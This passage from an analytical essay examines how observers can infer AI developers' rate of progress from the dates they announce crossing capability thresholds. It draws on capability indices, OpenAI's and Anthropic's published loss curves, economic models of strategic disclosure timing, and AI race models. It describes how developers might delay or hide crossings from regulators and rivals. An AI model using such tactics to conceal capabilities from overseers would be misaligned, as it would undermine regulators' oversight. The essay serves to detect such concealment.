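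An observer who is sure that progress accelerated may not know what form the acceleration took. If the developer jumped once to 2.5 units a month and stayed there, the next 10 units should take four months. If its speed keeps rising by half from one interval to the next, they should take less than three. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) faced the same problem with far more data. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and to other models, with progress two to three times faster for reasoning models. But several accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

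### When the spacing is unknown

The main weakness of the method is that it requires knowing how far apart the thresholds are. The running example assumes that each gap is 10 units. If the gaps were instead 15, 9 and 6 units, a developer moving at a constant 1.5 units a month would cross the thresholds on the same dates, at months 0, 10, 16 and 20. The dates alone therefore can't show whether the developer sped up or the thresholds got closer together.

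Even on a numerical scale, thresholds that look evenly spaced can require different amounts of progress. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer with thresholds at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours would therefore seem to slow down sharply after the second one, even if it were improving at a constant rate.

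Comparing two developers over the same pair of thresholds gives the ratio of their speeds, even if the distance between the thresholds is unknown. If that distance is d and the developers progress at rates m₁ and m₂ per month, the first takes d/m₁ months and the second takes d/m₂. Dividing the first interval by the second cancels d and leaves m₂/m₁.

The second developer from earlier crossed the same four thresholds at months 0, 4, 10 and 20. It covered the first gap in 4 months and the first developer took 10, so it was 2.5 times as fast there. On the last gap the times were reversed, so the first developer was 2.5 times as fast. Whatever the distances between thresholds, the first developer's speed relative to the second's rose by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25. We can't tell from this comparison whether the first developer sped up or the second slowed down. The comparison also requires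 both developers to use the same thresholds, which companies don't do at present. Pachocki's proposed common limits would come closer to providing shared thresholds, but companies would still need comparable measurements.

Estimating each developer's speed separately is useful even when everyone's scores are public. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that is still running, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that the speed-up in the industry's best scores in 2024 was a speed-up at OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope doubled too. Anthropic's original slope had been slightly steeper than OpenAI's, so its new slope was also steeper, and it took the lead.

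An observer who recorded only the first company to reach each threshold would have seen the pace roughly double once, in 2024. They would have missed Anthropic's own doubling, which mostly let it catch up with a frontier that had already sped up. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change may simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later than it did at OpenAI, but the slopes alone don't establish the cause.

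### Placing thresholds on an outside scale

The other remedy is to find out where the thresholds lie on a scale that the developer did not invent. The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They assigned each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions is spread. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

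score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, this puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the paper fixes them by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published index rescales the same kind of scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These choices don't affect acceleration, which is a ratio of two speeds, because moving the zero changes neither speed and changing the unit multiplies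 both by the same number.

A threshold lies between the scores of the last model the developer found to be below it and the first model found to be above it. Suppose these scores are 140 and 144 for one threshold, and 150 and 153 for the next. The thresholds are then between 6 and 13 points apart. If the developer took six months to get from one to the other, its speed was between 12 and 26 points a year.

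That range is wide even without counting errors in the scores. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4. At a typical frontier pace of 16.6 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress.

More basically, a general index may not track the ability that a threshold describes. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent a model's capability, which they acknowledge is not literally true. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one that involves images. A threshold for biological weapons could be even further from what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found clear accelerations in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models intensively. Its fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code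 and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The spacing of a scale affects estimates of speed more than its unit does. Ho and colleagues found that a constant rate of improvement on their index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, by a factor of about 7.6 a year. Suppose a developer improving at this rate sets evenly spaced thresholds at time horizons of 1, 11, 21 and 31 hours. It will take about 14 months to get from the first to the second, four months to reach the third and two to reach the fourth. Progress will appear to accelerate sharply when measured in hours, but not when measured on the index. A claim of acceleration is therefore more convincing if it also holds on a second scale built from different tests.

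Estimates of how fast time horizons grow tend to be more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time could be wrong if the error grows with task difficulty, for instance because the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled. ErnestScribbler had no data to rule this out.

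Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. A company that publishes many small improvements will set new records more often than one that combines them into a big release, even if both improve equally fast. Epoch AI guarded against this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models and taking a value from those lines for every day.

### Learning from silence

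Months without an announcement are also evidence of the speed of progress. If a developer announces crossings promptly, it did not cross the next threshold in any of those months.

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be fast, with an average wait of 4 months between crossings, or slow, with an average wait of 12. Suppose also that the waits are exponential, meaning that the chance of a crossing is the same every month however long the wait has already been. Six months then pass without an announcement. The probability of this is e^(−6/4), or 22%, for a fast developer and e^(−6/12), or 61%, for a slow one. Since the two cases were equally likely at the start, the probability that the developer is fast falls from 50% to 22/(22 + 61), or about 27%.

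Fast developers cross thresholds three times as often as slow ones, so an announcement triples the odds that the developer is fast. If it comes at the end of those six months, it brings the probability from 27% back up to about 52%. So a six-month wait and the announcement that ends it are together almost no evidence either way, while a longer wait before an announcement is evidence that the developer is slow.

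The strength of the evidence from a period without announcements depends on how the waits are distributed. The Brownian model, with thresholds 10 units apart and s = 1, gives quite different results for the same two average waits.

| Months of silence | Chance that the developer is fast, exponential waits | The same, Brownian model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 48% |
| 6 | 27% | 2% |
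| 12 | 12% | Practically zero |

In the Brownian model, three months without an announcement is very weak evidence of slow progress, because even a fast developer needs time to cover 10 units. By six months, a fast developer should almost certainly have covered that distance. In the exponential version, a long silence is weaker evidence of slow progress, since the next threshold might just be far away. That version probably suits an observer who doesn't know the spacing between thresholds.

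Ignoring the time since the last announcement leads to estimates that are too high. In the running example, the average speed at month 20 is 1.5 units a month. If there is still no fifth announcement by month 26, the developer has covered at least 30 units but fewer than 40, so its average over the 26 months is between 1.15 and 1.54. Someone who keeps quoting 1.5 is assuming that the developer is about to cross another threshold. The speed of the last interval, 2.5 units a month, now looks doubtful too, because at that speed a wait of more than six months has a probability of about 2%.

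These estimates assume that the developer would have announced crossing the threshold. If it might have crossed the threshold without saying so, the same six months without an announcement are weaker evidence about the speed of progress.

### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Threshold announcements are still too few and too vague to test the method properly. The best real series for testing it are the measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026, which have dates, a numerical scale and a visible change of slope.

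Both companies published pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The tester runs the model on a text and records the probability it gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. A loss of 0.904, roughly the figure for GPT-4o, means that their geometric average is about 40%. OpenAI tested all its models on the same text from its own code, which was not in their training data.

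Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. Their chart shows the company's newest internal model, but they did not use it to fit the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's figures for this speedup range from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

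If OpenAI had set a threshold at every 0.02 of loss and published only the dates on which it reached them, those dates would have been about 11 months apart before the break in METR's fitted lines and about seven weeks apart after it. An observer with only that short list of dates would have found the same sevenfold change.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, well below those of GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4.5 was unusually large and that the much later GPT-5.5 scored about the same. GPT-4.5 would therefore have crossed a threshold of 0.88 early, and the next threshold would probably have remained uncrossed for a long time before a rapid series of crossings began. The dates would still have shown a sharp acceleration,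 but with an early crossing and a long gap that METR's straight lines do not show.

For this series, the method can recover a large change in the rate at which loss fell from the dates alone. But most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI's models did not become more capable seven times as fast.

The main reason is that loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. The summary by oaoage lists four OpenAI models with their losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

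| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights GPT-4o and o3, which score 22 points apart despite having practically the same loss. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the frontier's usual pace, and tracking only loss would have missed it. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses.

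Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress isn't reflected in lower loss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted their scores on the Epoch index from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for models that can't be downloaded, such as OpenAI's.

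If the faster fall in loss had carried over fully into capability, the broader indices should have shown a break at about the same time, but Techkoll reports that METR saw none in either the Epoch index or its own capability index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the modelling method behind METR's index. In a research note on December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Improvements in that skill could raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moved, and OpenAI's mix of progress in loss and progress in token use may have changed over time. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits the table above, in which o3 gained so much over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

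Another reason the factor of seven is so large is that the earlier slope was so small. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of its progress came from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break is mainly OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, around March 2026.

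As a rough calculation, suppose that the six months at the new slope also delivered the work of the previous two years. The total fall in loss over those two and a half years is about 0.12, or 0.05 a year, which is a little over twice the earlier slope instead of seven times. gw argues that METR should have treated this explanation as the default until a better one was found, but does not claim to have proved it. That seems reasonable, though the explanation doesn't show that the faster pace will stop. The same pattern could follow any agreed pause. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that companies held at a limit on pretraining would use the time to find better training methods. If they did, the first interval after the pause would be unusually short.

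Some critics have questioned the measurements. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says the figures may not correct for this. But that change came long before February 2026, so it can't easily explain a break at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but can't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov got nearly the same result whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material, so this objection is less worrying.

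Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. Two companies that now improve at the same rate can have very different accelerations if their earlier rates differed. If both now cut their loss by 0.15 a year, but one used to cut it by 0.02 and the other by 0.075, the first is improving 7.5 times as fast as before and the second only twice as fast. A large acceleration is therefore not evidence that a company is ahead of its rivals or improving faster than they are.

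Each company measured loss on its own code, so nobody can compare their loss levels. oaoage reports that the slopes are comparable, but Anthropic splits text more finely, which makes its slope shallower for the same progress. The ratio of a company's later slope to its earlier one is safer to compare, because a constant factor like this cancels out.

Because of that cancellation, keeping the test set private did little to conceal OpenAI's acceleration. Outsiders can't see the code, repeat the measurement or independently judge how much progress a fall of 0.01 represents. But even if OpenAI had erased every number from the vertical axis of its chart, anyone with a ruler could have found that the second line was about seven times as steep as the first. Pachocki published the figures on November 22, and METR published the ratio two days later.

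## Correcting for a developer that chooses when to announce

A developer that has not bound itself to a disclosure rule can hold a crossing back and announce it on whatever day suits it. The observer then sees

announced interval = true interval + (later delay − earlier delay)

A constant delay has little effect on the estimated speed. If a developer announces every threshold three months late, the time between announcements still equals the time between thresholds, so the estimate is right but three months out of date. Progress looks slower than it is if the delays grow from one announcement to the next, and faster if they shrink.

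Delaying some announcements by a few months can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose a developer moves at a constant 1.5 units a month and crosses thresholds 10 units apart at months 0, 6.7, 13.3 and 20. It announces the first and last crossings immediately, but delays announcing the second by 3.3 months and the third by 2.7. The announcements then come at months 0, 10, 16 and 20, as in the running example. An observer who treats those dates as the crossing dates will conclude that the developer's speed rose from 1 to 2.5 units a month.

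Whether such delays are likely depends on whose reaction matters most to the developer, since a public statement reaches investors, regulators and rivals at once. Investors usually welcome a fast crossing. A regulator may respond by tightening its rules, which gives the developer a reason to look slow (the ratchet effect). A rival may give up or work harder. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubling, but kept most of METR's key evidence from rivals.

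Economists who study disclosure call evidence good or bad depending on how the audience will react to it. Evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold can therefore be good when the audience is investors and bad when it is a regulator. Most of the results below assume a single audience, so an observer has to choose one before applying them.

### What an observer can infer from silence

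In the simplest model, a developer can't hide anything. Suppose investors know that a developer has just finished a round of tests and that it has crossed zero, one, two or three new thresholds, with equal probability. They value the developer by the number of crossings they expect. If they infer nothing from silence, they expect 1.5 crossings from a silent developer, so a developer with two or three does better by disclosing. Investors realize this and expect only 0.5 from a developer that is still silent. Now a developer with one crossing discloses too. Only a developer with none stays silent, so investors can infer from its silence that it has crossed no new thresholds.

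Economists call this unraveling. A 2011 draft of *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz) traces the result to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom around 1980 and lists its main conditions: everyone knows that the firm has the information, disclosure costs nothing, and the audience can verify what the firm discloses.

Dye (1985) dropped the first condition. If investors aren't sure that the developer has any results, a developer with poor ones can pass for a developer with none. Let p be the probability that it has results, and F(x) the probability that a result falls below x. Investors' estimate of a silent developer, x, then has to satisfy

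x = [(1 − p) × overall average + p × F(x) × average of results below x] / [(1 − p) + p × F(x)]

A developer discloses any result above x and hides the rest. In the example with zero to three crossings, let p be 50%. Half the time the developer has no results, and investors expect 1.5 crossings. A quarter of the time it is hiding zero or one crossing, for an average of 0.5. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, investors who hear nothing estimate about 1.17 crossings, so a developer with one crossing prefers to stay silent. If investors were 90% sure that the developer had results, a developer with results would stay silent only if it had no crossings.

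Silence about a released model should count for more than silence about an internal one. Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, so readers know the tests took place and can notice what is missing. Readers often don't know that an internal model exists.

An observer can estimate the probability that a silent developer has crossed a threshold. Suppose the odds are even that it has crossed by now, and that it would have announced a crossing with a probability of 60%. The probability that it crossed and kept quiet is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability that it didn't cross is 0.5. Given silence, the probability of a crossing is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. It would be zero if the developer always announced crossings promptly. The result depends heavily on the assumed 60% chance of an announcement. The observer might raise that to 90% for a developer seeking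 investors, which leaves a 9% chance of a hidden crossing, or lower it to 20% for one that fears its regulator, which leaves a 44% chance.

The same correction applies to estimates of speed. In the earlier example with exponential waits, six months of silence lowered the probability that a developer was fast from 50% to 27%. If the developer announces 60% of its crossings and never reveals the others, the same silence lowers it only to 35%.

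### Waiting for better conditions

Dye's firm decides once. A developer can also wait and see what happens, and two models show why it might.

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models a firm that may hold private information while the public waits for related news, such as a report on market conditions. Investors don't know whether the firm has learned anything, and its managers want a high market value. In a summary of the paper, Acharya explains that disclosure is irreversible, so a firm that discloses good results today gives up the chance that favorable public news would raise its price even further if it stayed silent. Firms therefore wait longer than they would with no news on the way, and may disclose nothing just before the news arrives. If the news is bad, investors mark down every silent firm, and a firm whose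 private results are better than the new, lower estimate has reason to disclose at once. Good news has the opposite effect because it raises the value of staying silent.

In this model, announcements cluster after bad news. Acharya notes that this matches evidence on company earnings, where warnings within an industry cluster but good news doesn't. The result holds only if firms can disclose before the outside news arrives, as AI developers generally can.

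Suppose three AI developers cross a threshold in months 2, 7 and 11, and all three delay announcing it until a fourth company releases a much-anticipated model. The model appears in month 12 and disappoints, investors start to doubt the industry, and the three developers announce within weeks of each other. An observer who assumes that each developer crossed the threshold when it announced will see a year of stagnation followed by a surge.

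The second model concerns a firm that can withhold more than one piece of news. The published version of *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) proved that investors read the same piece of news more favorably if the firm discloses it later. One might expect the reverse, since a firm that discloses early seems less likely to be hiding something.

In their model, a manager may learn two signals about the firm's value, each in either of two periods. Suppose the manager discloses one signal and investors must estimate the other. If the disclosure came late, investors can rule out one more case, in which the manager knew the other signal early and it was good enough to disclose on its own then, because the manager would have disclosed it. Ruling out this case always raises their estimate. It is bad news about any signal the manager is hiding, but it also makes it less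 likely that the manager is hiding one, and the second effect is larger. Any hidden signal above investors' current estimate would have been disclosed by now, so the cases they rule out all lie below that estimate, and removing below-average cases raises the average.

The theorem assumes that the firm's value is fixed and that good firms don't get their information any sooner than bad ones. Capability thresholds violate the second assumption, because a fast developer crosses them sooner. Appearing to cross late hurts a developer that wants to look fast, and this harm may outweigh the advantage that Guttman and colleagues found.

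### Evidence with a date on it

Neither model accounts for whether the audience can tell how old the evidence is, which is the main question in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026). The paper's examples include audit reports and signed contracts, which carry verifiable dates, and old news photographs, which often don't.

The model can be illustrated with a developer that either leads its rivals or trails them. Its position switches at random times, and neither the developer nor the observer can see it directly. At a random date, the developer obtains one piece of evidence about its position on that day. It can't forge the evidence, but it can disclose it immediately, later or never. It always wants the observer to think it is leading. When the developer discloses the evidence, the observer learns what it shows but has to guess its age unless it is timestamped.

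With timestamps, the developer discloses good evidence at once. Suppose a test result in March shows that it leads. From May onward, observers will believe the same thing whether it discloses the result in March or waits until May, namely that it was leading in March and may have slipped since. Waiting therefore gains the developer nothing, and its reputation is lower for two months than it could have been.

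It discloses bad evidence after a delay that an observer could calculate in advance. Take one set of rates that Kolb and Zhou use for illustration, read them as yearly rates, and start from even odds. The developer's position then changes about once a year in either direction, and evidence takes two years to arrive on average. If it was trailing a years ago, the probability that it leads now is

½ × (1 − e^(−2a))

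In this model, when a developer discloses bad news, observers' belief that it leads depends on how old the news is. That belief is zero for fresh evidence, 32% after six months and about 45% after 14 months. If the developer stays silent, observers suspect that it may be hiding something, and their belief that it leads settles at about 45%. Disclosure would therefore lower the developer's reputation before 14 months, but after that the developer does better by proving that its bad news is old. Disclosure also stops observers from holding the lack of good news against it, because evidence arrives only once in the model.

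This equilibrium is the only one, and the delay doesn't depend on how patient the developer is. But if trailing were permanent, old bad evidence would be as damaging as new, and the developer would never disclose it.

### Evidence without a date

Without timestamps, a developer can pass off old good evidence as fresh. If observers expect immediate disclosure, a developer that waits a little will convince them that it was leading on the later date, so its reputation will start to fade later too. The cost is a lower reputation during the wait. Let q be the current belief that the developer leads, r the rate at which it discounts the future, and λ₁ and λ₀ the rates at which leaders become trailers and trailers become leaders. A short wait of length ε costs about (1 − q)ε and gains about λ₁ε/(λ₀ + λ₁ + r), so waiting pays if

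q > (λ₀ + r) / (λ₀ + λ₁ + r)

A developer with a high reputation therefore has more reason to delay, because it loses little while it waits. Kolb and Zhou work out what follows when trailing is permanent, so that λ₀ is zero. In one of their examples, λ₁ and r are both 0.5 and observers start out 95% sure that the developer leads. The equilibrium has three phases:

- At first the developer discloses nothing, and observers think it increasingly likely that it is sitting on good evidence. Kolb and Zhou call this stockpiling.
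- It then starts to disclose at random times, slowly at first and then faster. This is purging.
- From a certain date on, it has nothing old left and discloses good evidence as soon as it arrives.

The second phase has to be gradual. If observers expected every developer with old evidence to disclose on the same day, they would discount anything disclosed that day as possibly stale. A developer that waited one more day would seem to have fresh evidence, so none of them would want to disclose on the expected day. With these rates, a developer with a starting reputation between 50% and 75% would skip the first phase, and one that started at 50% or lower would disclose immediately from the beginning.

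Because Kolb and Zhou give each developer only one piece of evidence, the phases describe what an observer would see across many similar companies, not a series of announcements from one company. The observer would see no announcements for a while, and then a period with more announcements than new crossings. Progress across the industry would seem to surge even if companies had been crossing thresholds at a steady rate. For a single company with several pieces of evidence, Kolb and Zhou show only that the company still has an initial incentive to delay, again assuming the bad state is permanent. Even with one piece of evidence per developer, there are other equilibria, including one in which developers disclose the oldest evidence first.

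Developers may disclose bad evidence in bursts when it has no timestamp. In this case the developer is impatient, and a developer that is trailing may not stay behind. If it disclosed bad evidence immediately, observers would assume the evidence was fresh and conclude that the developer was currently trailing. If developers disclose only on widely spaced dates, observers know the evidence could have arisen at any time since the previous date, so they judge it less harshly. In one example, with the same switching rates as before but much more frequent evidence, a burst every 0.4 years is an equilibrium. The more impatient the developer, the longer it can postpone bad news, with no upper limit. It may never disclose any if observers assume that unexpected bad evidence is fresh.

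When the audience is a regulator, a crossing is bad evidence for the developer. If the regulator worries about the capability itself, the bad state may be permanent, because developers rarely lose capabilities, and the model then predicts silence with or without timestamps. If the regulator mainly worries about dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, the developer can leave the bad state by adding safeguards. It then has a reason to announce an old crossing, and a timestamp would help show that the crossing was old.

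Kolb and Zhou also prove that a developer gains nothing on average from choosing when to announce, as long as observers correctly anticipate its strategy. Losses in some cases cancel the gains from delay in others, because observers adjust what they infer from silence. Observers who take every date at face value don't make this adjustment.

### Hiding breakthroughs in a race

Besides forming an opinion of the developer, a rival can change how hard it works or use what it has learned.

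*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms racing through two stages of research without knowing whether the first stage is solvable. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution for a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to start on the second stage. Both firms pay to stay in the race and will quit if they go long enough without success.

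The only symmetric equilibrium has two cutoff dates. A firm that succeeds before the first one discloses, because its rival still has plenty of time to succeed and claim a share of the reward. A firm that succeeds between the two dates keeps the solution secret, because its rival is about to quit and disclosure could keep it going. A firm that hasn't succeeded by the second date drops out. In a numerical example in which a solvable first stage takes a year on average, firms disclose any success in about the first five weeks and hide any success in the next ten. If research costs a quarter as much, they disclose for about 16 months, but the secretive period still lasts ten weeks. An observer who sees no disclosure after the first cutoff could easily mistake secrecy for stalled research.

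A threshold announcement reveals much less than a technical solution does. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) examines a case closer to an announcement, in which a firm can prove that it has made a breakthrough without revealing how. The news discourages a rival that is still behind but makes a rival that has already caught up work harder. Kocourek therefore finds that a firm never reveals its breakthrough once its rival has revealed one.

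Whether a firm reveals first depends on how difficult the research is. If it is hard enough, a firm reveals immediately, because its rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If it is easy, neither firm ever reveals. At intermediate difficulty, each firm reveals with some probability until a deadline and never afterwards. By then the rival is probably still behind, but it is likely enough to have caught up that revealing is no longer worthwhile. Kocourek established several of these results numerically rather than by proof.

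Relying on announcement dates can distort comparisons between developers. The second company to reach a threshold may say nothing, so an observer who waits for its announcement will overestimate how far it is behind the first.

High stakes can also favor secrecy. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) model a firm that can either patent and license a useful intermediate technology or keep it secret. Patenting alerts the firm's rival, which can then stop looking for the same technology and try to finish with an older one, while secrecy lets the rival waste time on research the firm has already done. Under some conditions on research speeds, firms conceal when the final prize is large and the law strongly protects those who used a technology before someone else patented it. With a moderate prize, they share, and innovation speeds up. Kim and Poggi note that prior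 use can be harder to establish in software than in manufacturing, so this protection may be weaker for AI developers. Patent law is an unreliable remedy for secrecy, since *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that stronger patent rights need not lead firms to disclose more.

Even people who share a technology may hold back small advances. In *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023), they put less effort into improving the technology once it becomes good enough to use. A small improvement can reduce effort so much that everyone ends up worse off, so the person who finds it may prefer to discard it. An observer would see fewer, larger advances than the group actually made.

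### Checking a series for chosen dates

An observer can correct for discretion in four steps.

1. Separate the dates that the developer chose from those that a law, a reporting schedule or a product launch largely determined. Delays are likely to vary more among the chosen dates.
2. Bound each chosen date from both sides, as before, but start the range no earlier than the longest plausible delay before the announcement.
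3. Work out how much delay it would take to remove the acceleration. In the running example, if random variation is ignored, a constant speed fits the dates only if at least one announcement was 3.3 months late or more. If the observer can rule out a delay that long, the developer must have sped up.
4. Rely more on long spans than on short ones. A three-month change in delay distorts a 20-month span by 15% and a four-month interval by 75%.

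Some patterns should make an observer allow for longer delays.

| Pattern | Possible reason | Effect on estimated speed | What a timestamp would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long silence, then several announcements close together | The developer stockpiled good results | Too low at first, then too high, which looks like acceleration | Restores the true intervals |
| Several developers announce just after bad news about the industry | Each was waiting for the news | The industry seems to stall and then surge | Shows which crossings came before the news |
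| No announcement after a rival has announced | Revealing second would only spur the rival | Too low, and the developer seems further behind than it is | Nothing until the developer discloses |
| A crossing announced together with finished safeguards | The developer held back news that might alarm a regulator | Too low until the announcement, and possibly too high just after it | Proves how old the crossing is |
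| An announcement just before a share sale or funding round | The developer saved up good news or rushed a finding | Too low before the event if it saved the news, too high if it rushed | Exposes saved-up news, but can't date a crossing that is only forecast |

None of these patterns proves that a developer chose its dates strategically. Real progress also comes in clusters, for instance when one new model crosses several thresholds at once.

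For the steady developer at the start of this section, test logs from months 6.7 and 13.3 would show that it never accelerated. If observers came to expect such logs, a developer that wanted to look fast would lose its reason to delay its announcements. But a timestamped test proves only that the developer had crossed the threshold by that day. A developer that wanted to look slow could publish a later test and withhold an earlier one. To rule that out, an observer would need a complete record of its tests, kept by an outside auditor.

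## Judging what rivals and regulators will do with the estimate

Hiding speed takes effort and somewhat reduces trust in the developer, so it makes sense only if someone would react badly to the truth. A rival that learns how fast a developer is moving may work harder or give up, but it may also spend less on safety or offer a deal. In formal models of these reactions, openness is the better choice more often than one might expect, but it is dangerous in some races.

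### Races in which teams can see each other

The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

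A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore prefers defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams are evenly matched, neither takes any precautions.

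When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary a lot. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Each team knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
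| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Such ignorance seemed close to reality in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know a lot about their own models, so the practical choice is between keeping capabilities private and making them public. The last two columns compare these cases, and the results are mixed. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

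In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by L wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mL))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is in the race. A lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m is 2 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

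Public information has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close together cut safety to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gives little advantage, so even close rivals stay careful and publicity lowers the risk on balance. Publicity is more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity of 0.9, publicity becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of m = 6. Whatever the states know, the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each side's own caution protects it less. This extension fits AI better than the basic model does, since several companies train and deploy frontier models.

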